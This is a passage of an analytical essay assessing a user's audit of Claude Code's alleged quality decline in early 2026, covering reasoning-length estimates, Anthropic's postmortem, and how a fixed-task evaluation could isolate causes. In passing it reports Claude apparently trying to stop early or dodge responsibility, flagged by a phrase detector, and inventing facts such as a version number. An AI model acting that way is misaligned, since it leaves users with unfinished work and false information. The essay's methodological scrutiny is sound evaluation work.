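| January 26 (from January 30 only) | 21.8 |
| February 2 | 6.3 |
| February 9 | 5.2 |
| February 16 | 2.8 |
| February 23 | 3.2 |
| March 2 | 2.5 |
| March 9 | 2.2 |
| March 16 | 1.7 |
| March 23 | 2.0 |
| March 30 (to April 1 only) | 1.6 |

The steepest drop in reads per edit, from 21.8 to 6.3, falls within the audit's "good" period. Either the tool was already getting worse in the first week of February, or reads per edit can vary enormously with the work. The second explanation seems more likely for the first few days, when there were few edits. It may also explain the later decline, because the work changed too.

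In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a software project, and in early March, five to ten or more across ten projects. Some of the March sessions started helper agents to do research and review code, and these helpers made 26% of that month's requests to the model. If a helper reads a file and the main agent then edits it, an audit that looks for both actions in the same log will count an edit without a read. The new projects may also have involved more new code, which requires less reading to write.

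Comparing the same project before and after the suspected decline would have removed some of these differences, just as comparing attempts at the same problem controls for its difficulty. The audit reports March request counts by project, but not reads per edit.

The claim about wasted computing is the least reliable part of the audit. The audit reports that requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, and benvanik attributes a factor of 10 to 15 to failed attempts and corrections. But February also had 5,608 user prompts, and each prompt normally needs at least one request to the model. The February count is therefore almost certainly missing most of its data, a problem the audit reports for January. As a result, the 80-fold increase in requests and the 122-fold increase in estimated cost can't show how much of the growth came from waste and how much from a larger workload.

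### A detector built from the bad weeks

In the audit, a script caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility 173 times after March 8 and zero times before. The script searches the model's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point", and makes the model keep working if it finds one.

benvanik added each phrase after a specific incident, and considered the script unnecessary during the good period. A detector made this way will find more matches in the bad period even if the model behaves equally badly in both, because each period may have its own wording. It's like writing a list of the excuses one student gave this term, finding none of them in last term's letters, and concluding that the student never made excuses before. A fairer test would draw phrases from both periods, fix the list, and run it on logs that played no part in choosing them.

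The phrases also match harmless messages. The script looks for "existing bug" anywhere in the text, so it counts "I fixed the existing bug in the parser" as dodging responsibility. "Next session" is also on the list and could easily appear in a description of login code. Reading a random sample of the 173 matches would have shown roughly how many were correct.

Claude drafted the report, as benvanik discloses. If Claude had become as careless as the report describes, someone needed to check its analysis by hand, and several errors suggest that nobody fully did. The report gives a total of 173 matches, but the counts add up to 149 by category and 176 by date. It also calls 5 p.m. the worst hour for reasoning length, but its table has a lower figure for 7 p.m.

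The report also draws a wrong conclusion from its hourly data. The ratio between the longest and shortest hourly median signatures rose from 2.6 before redaction to 8.8 afterwards, which the report takes as a sign that Anthropic had begun to ration reasoning when its servers were busy. The 8.8 comes from 1 a.m., which has only 13 blocks. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which has 50, the ratio is 2,616 to 988, or 2.6, the same as before redaction.

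### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, replied on GitHub and repeated his answer on Hacker News as bcherny. He wrote that redaction changed only what users could see, not how much the model reasoned. He named two other changes that did affect reasoning. Adaptive thinking became the default on February 9 with the launch of Opus 4.6, and the default effort setting went from high to medium on March 3.

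The audit's numbers support Cherny's claim that redaction hid the reasoning without shortening it. Nearly all of the drop in estimated length came before March 5, when the first redacted blocks appeared. The median estimates for two times of day were 553 and 607 characters up to March 7, and 589 and 485 afterwards. If hiding the reasoning had also shortened it, a clear drop should have followed. Cherny also suggested that the missing text had probably misled Claude when it analyzed the logs, but this doesn't affect the length estimates, which came from the signatures.

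But his explanation relies on changes to two defaults, which shouldn't affect someone who had overridden them. The audit's author, posting as "noxa", replied that the problems had occurred with effort at its maximum and adaptive thinking turned off. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary from that week, reports that Laurenzo gave the same answer about effort.

It isn't clear when the team chose these settings. If they chose them in March, after noticing problems, the defaults could explain the earlier decline. Another user pointed out that the effort setting doesn't control the helper agents, so the main sessions may have run at maximum effort while the helpers did not. A dated record of every change in settings would have answered both questions.

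Later in the discussion, Cherny examined five transcripts from another user and found a more specific fault. Every request had used high effort, but Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number. The turns with long reasoning were correct. This is surprising because AWS's documentation says Claude almost always reasons when effort is set to high.

The finding is plausible, but the user had sent those transcripts because something had gone wrong in them. To tell whether skipped reasoning caused the errors, one would also need to know how often Claude skipped it and was still right. Suppose Claude made errors on 20 of 1,000 turns without reasoning and on 20 of 1,000 similar turns with it. Half of the errors would come from turns without reasoning, even though skipping it made no difference. Cherny recommended turning off adaptive thinking as a workaround.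 The user tried this and reported similarly poor results, which suggests that adaptive thinking was not the only cause.

### Anthropic's postmortem

On April 23, Anthropic attributed the complaints to three changes in its products and said that none of them had affected the model when customers used it directly through the programming interface (API). The first was the lower effort setting, which Anthropic dates to March 4 and reversed on April 7, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". The second was the bug that, from March 26 to April 10, kept discarding earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

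The third change, made on April 16, was an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

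Removing one line while leaving the rest alone gives better evidence about cause than anything in the logs. But the postmortem doesn't give the number of evaluations, the number of tasks or the margin of error. If Anthropic ran 20 evaluations, chance alone could easily produce one drop of that size, though a drop in two models makes this less likely. The limit applied to visible messages, not hidden reasoning, so the result isn't evidence about shorter traces. It suggests that writing between tool calls helps the model somewhat, perhaps because it can reread those messages later.

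### Comparing the dates

| Date | What changed | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 – February 8 | No known change | Median block of about 2,200 characters |
| February 9 | Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking | Reads per edit fall from 5.2 that week to 2.8 the next |
| Late February | No known change | Median block of about 720 characters |
| March 3 – 4 | Default effort lowered | Median block of about 560 characters on March 1 – 5 |
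| March 5 – 12 | Reasoning hidden from logs | Median block of about 600 characters from March 12 |
| March 26 | Bug discards earlier reasoning | Interruptions reach 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls from March 24 |
| April 16 | 25-word limit | None, because the data end on April 1 |

Of the three causes Anthropic identified, only the effort setting could explain a decline around March 8. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms in the audit closely match these causes, but the dates don't support this. The 25-word limit came two weeks after the data end. The bug could have affected only the final week of data, and then only sessions left idle for an hour. Someone running ten sessions at once would leave many of them idle that long, so the bug might explain why interruptions nearly doubled in late March. But Anthropic also reports that an unrelated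 change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

Users were right that the product had changed and right to examine the amount of reasoning. Anthropic confirmed that it had lowered the default effort and that its own evaluations had at first failed to reproduce the problems. The audit's estimate that reasoning blocks had become shorter before redaction is also credible, and Cherny accepted that two changes could have contributed. The audit was wrong to treat redaction as the turning point. March 8, the first day most blocks were redacted, was also only four or five days after the change in effort, so the timing of a decline around then can't show which change caused it.

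Neither side has explained the February decline. By benvanik's estimate, the median block shrank by 67% before March, but the earliest cause in the postmortem dates from March 4. Adaptive thinking fits the date best, and Cherny named it himself, but the postmortem doesn't mention it. The postmortem also doesn't explain why problems would continue with adaptive thinking turned off.

A simpler possibility is that the audit compared two models. Its baseline for reasoning length ends on February 8, the day before the date Cherny gave for the launch of Opus 4.6. If the users switched to the new model around then, the baseline of 2,200 characters comes mostly from the previous model. *The Claude Code Nerf* argues that the model had not changed, but that can only apply to the weeks after the launch. If the logs recorded the model version, separating the figures by version would have been easy and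 might have explained much of the drop.

The evidence that nothing had gone wrong was also weak. Marginlab, an independent tracker, ran Claude Code on 50 programming tasks every day and showed no decline when the complaint appeared. But according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a single day's success rate had to move by about 13.8 percentage points to reach statistical significance. With 1,400 tasks, roughly a month of results, the threshold was 2.3 points, so a 3-point drop could go unnoticed for weeks. A co-author of the benchmark SWE-bench had made a similar criticism of a daily 50-task test in a discussion with Thariq of the Claude Code team, and recommended 300 tasks with five or ten runs a day.

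### An audit that could have identified the cause

A better audit would use a fixed set of tasks. The users could have taken these from their own projects by restoring the code to its state before a known change and asking Claude to make that change. Automated tests would grade the result. Tests miss problems such as poor naming, so programmers could also compare pairs of solutions without knowing which version produced each one.

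In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a tool similar to Claude Code, on the same 50 tasks. The success rate didn't improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. The surrounding software can therefore change how much a model writes and does without measurably changing its results. With only 50 tasks, though, the study could have missed modest gains or losses.

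For Claude Code, the audit would change one thing at a time:

| Suspected cause | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Reasoning summaries on and off | Worse results with summaries off |
| Lower default effort | High and medium effort | Worse results at medium effort |
| Adaptive thinking | Adaptive and fixed reasoning budgets | Fewer errors with a fixed budget |
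| A new model | Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | The same drop in length or reads per edit |
| Changes in the tool | Releases of Claude Code from February and March | Better results with the older release |
| Limits on subscribers | Subscription and direct API access | Better results through the API |
| More parallel work | One session and ten sessions | Worse results with ten |

Most of these comparisons were possible in April because users could change the settings. Running the same tasks through both a subscription and the API would have been especially useful, because it would have directly tested benvanik's suspicion that Anthropic was secretly limiting subscribers.

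The number of tasks depends on how small a drop the users want to detect. If both versions attempt the same tasks, then approximately

$$n = \frac{7.84\,D}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the drop in success rate and $D$ is the share of tasks that one version solves and the other doesn't. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% level of significance. If the versions disagree on 20% of tasks, detecting a 10-point drop takes about 160 tasks. A 3-point drop takes about 1,700. A tool that had really become unusable would have failed clearly on a few dozen.

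*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes several checks that would make the results easier to trust. They were designed to detect changes in a model's safety, but they apply equally well here. The first is to compare a model with itself. Chen and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that two runs of the same GPT-3.5 version gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of opinion questions. Two identical runs of Claude Code would likewise show how much success rates and reads per edit vary by chance.

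Another of Kaplan's checks is to cause a change of known size and see whether the measurement detects it. The users could have deliberately set effort to low and tracked reads per edit and the success rate. If reads per edit had barely moved, the drop from 6.6 to 2.0 would be poor evidence of reduced reasoning. If both measures had fallen sharply, the audit's central argument would be much stronger. The same test would show whether "simplest" and "oh wait" are related to effort. When a comparison finds no difference, Kaplan's method also includes reporting how large a difference could still exist, which Marginlab's reassuring status didn't make obvious.

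No experiment in April could fully recreate the service as it was in early February, because Anthropic may have changed things on its servers that users can't reverse. The users would have needed to run the fixed tasks every week from January and save the results, settings, model version and total reasoning per task. A drop in the success rate in the week of February 9 would then have pointed to the new model or adaptive thinking, and a drop in the first week of March to the effort setting. If the success rate had held steady while the reasoning got shorter, the users would have had good reason to look first at the change in their own workload.
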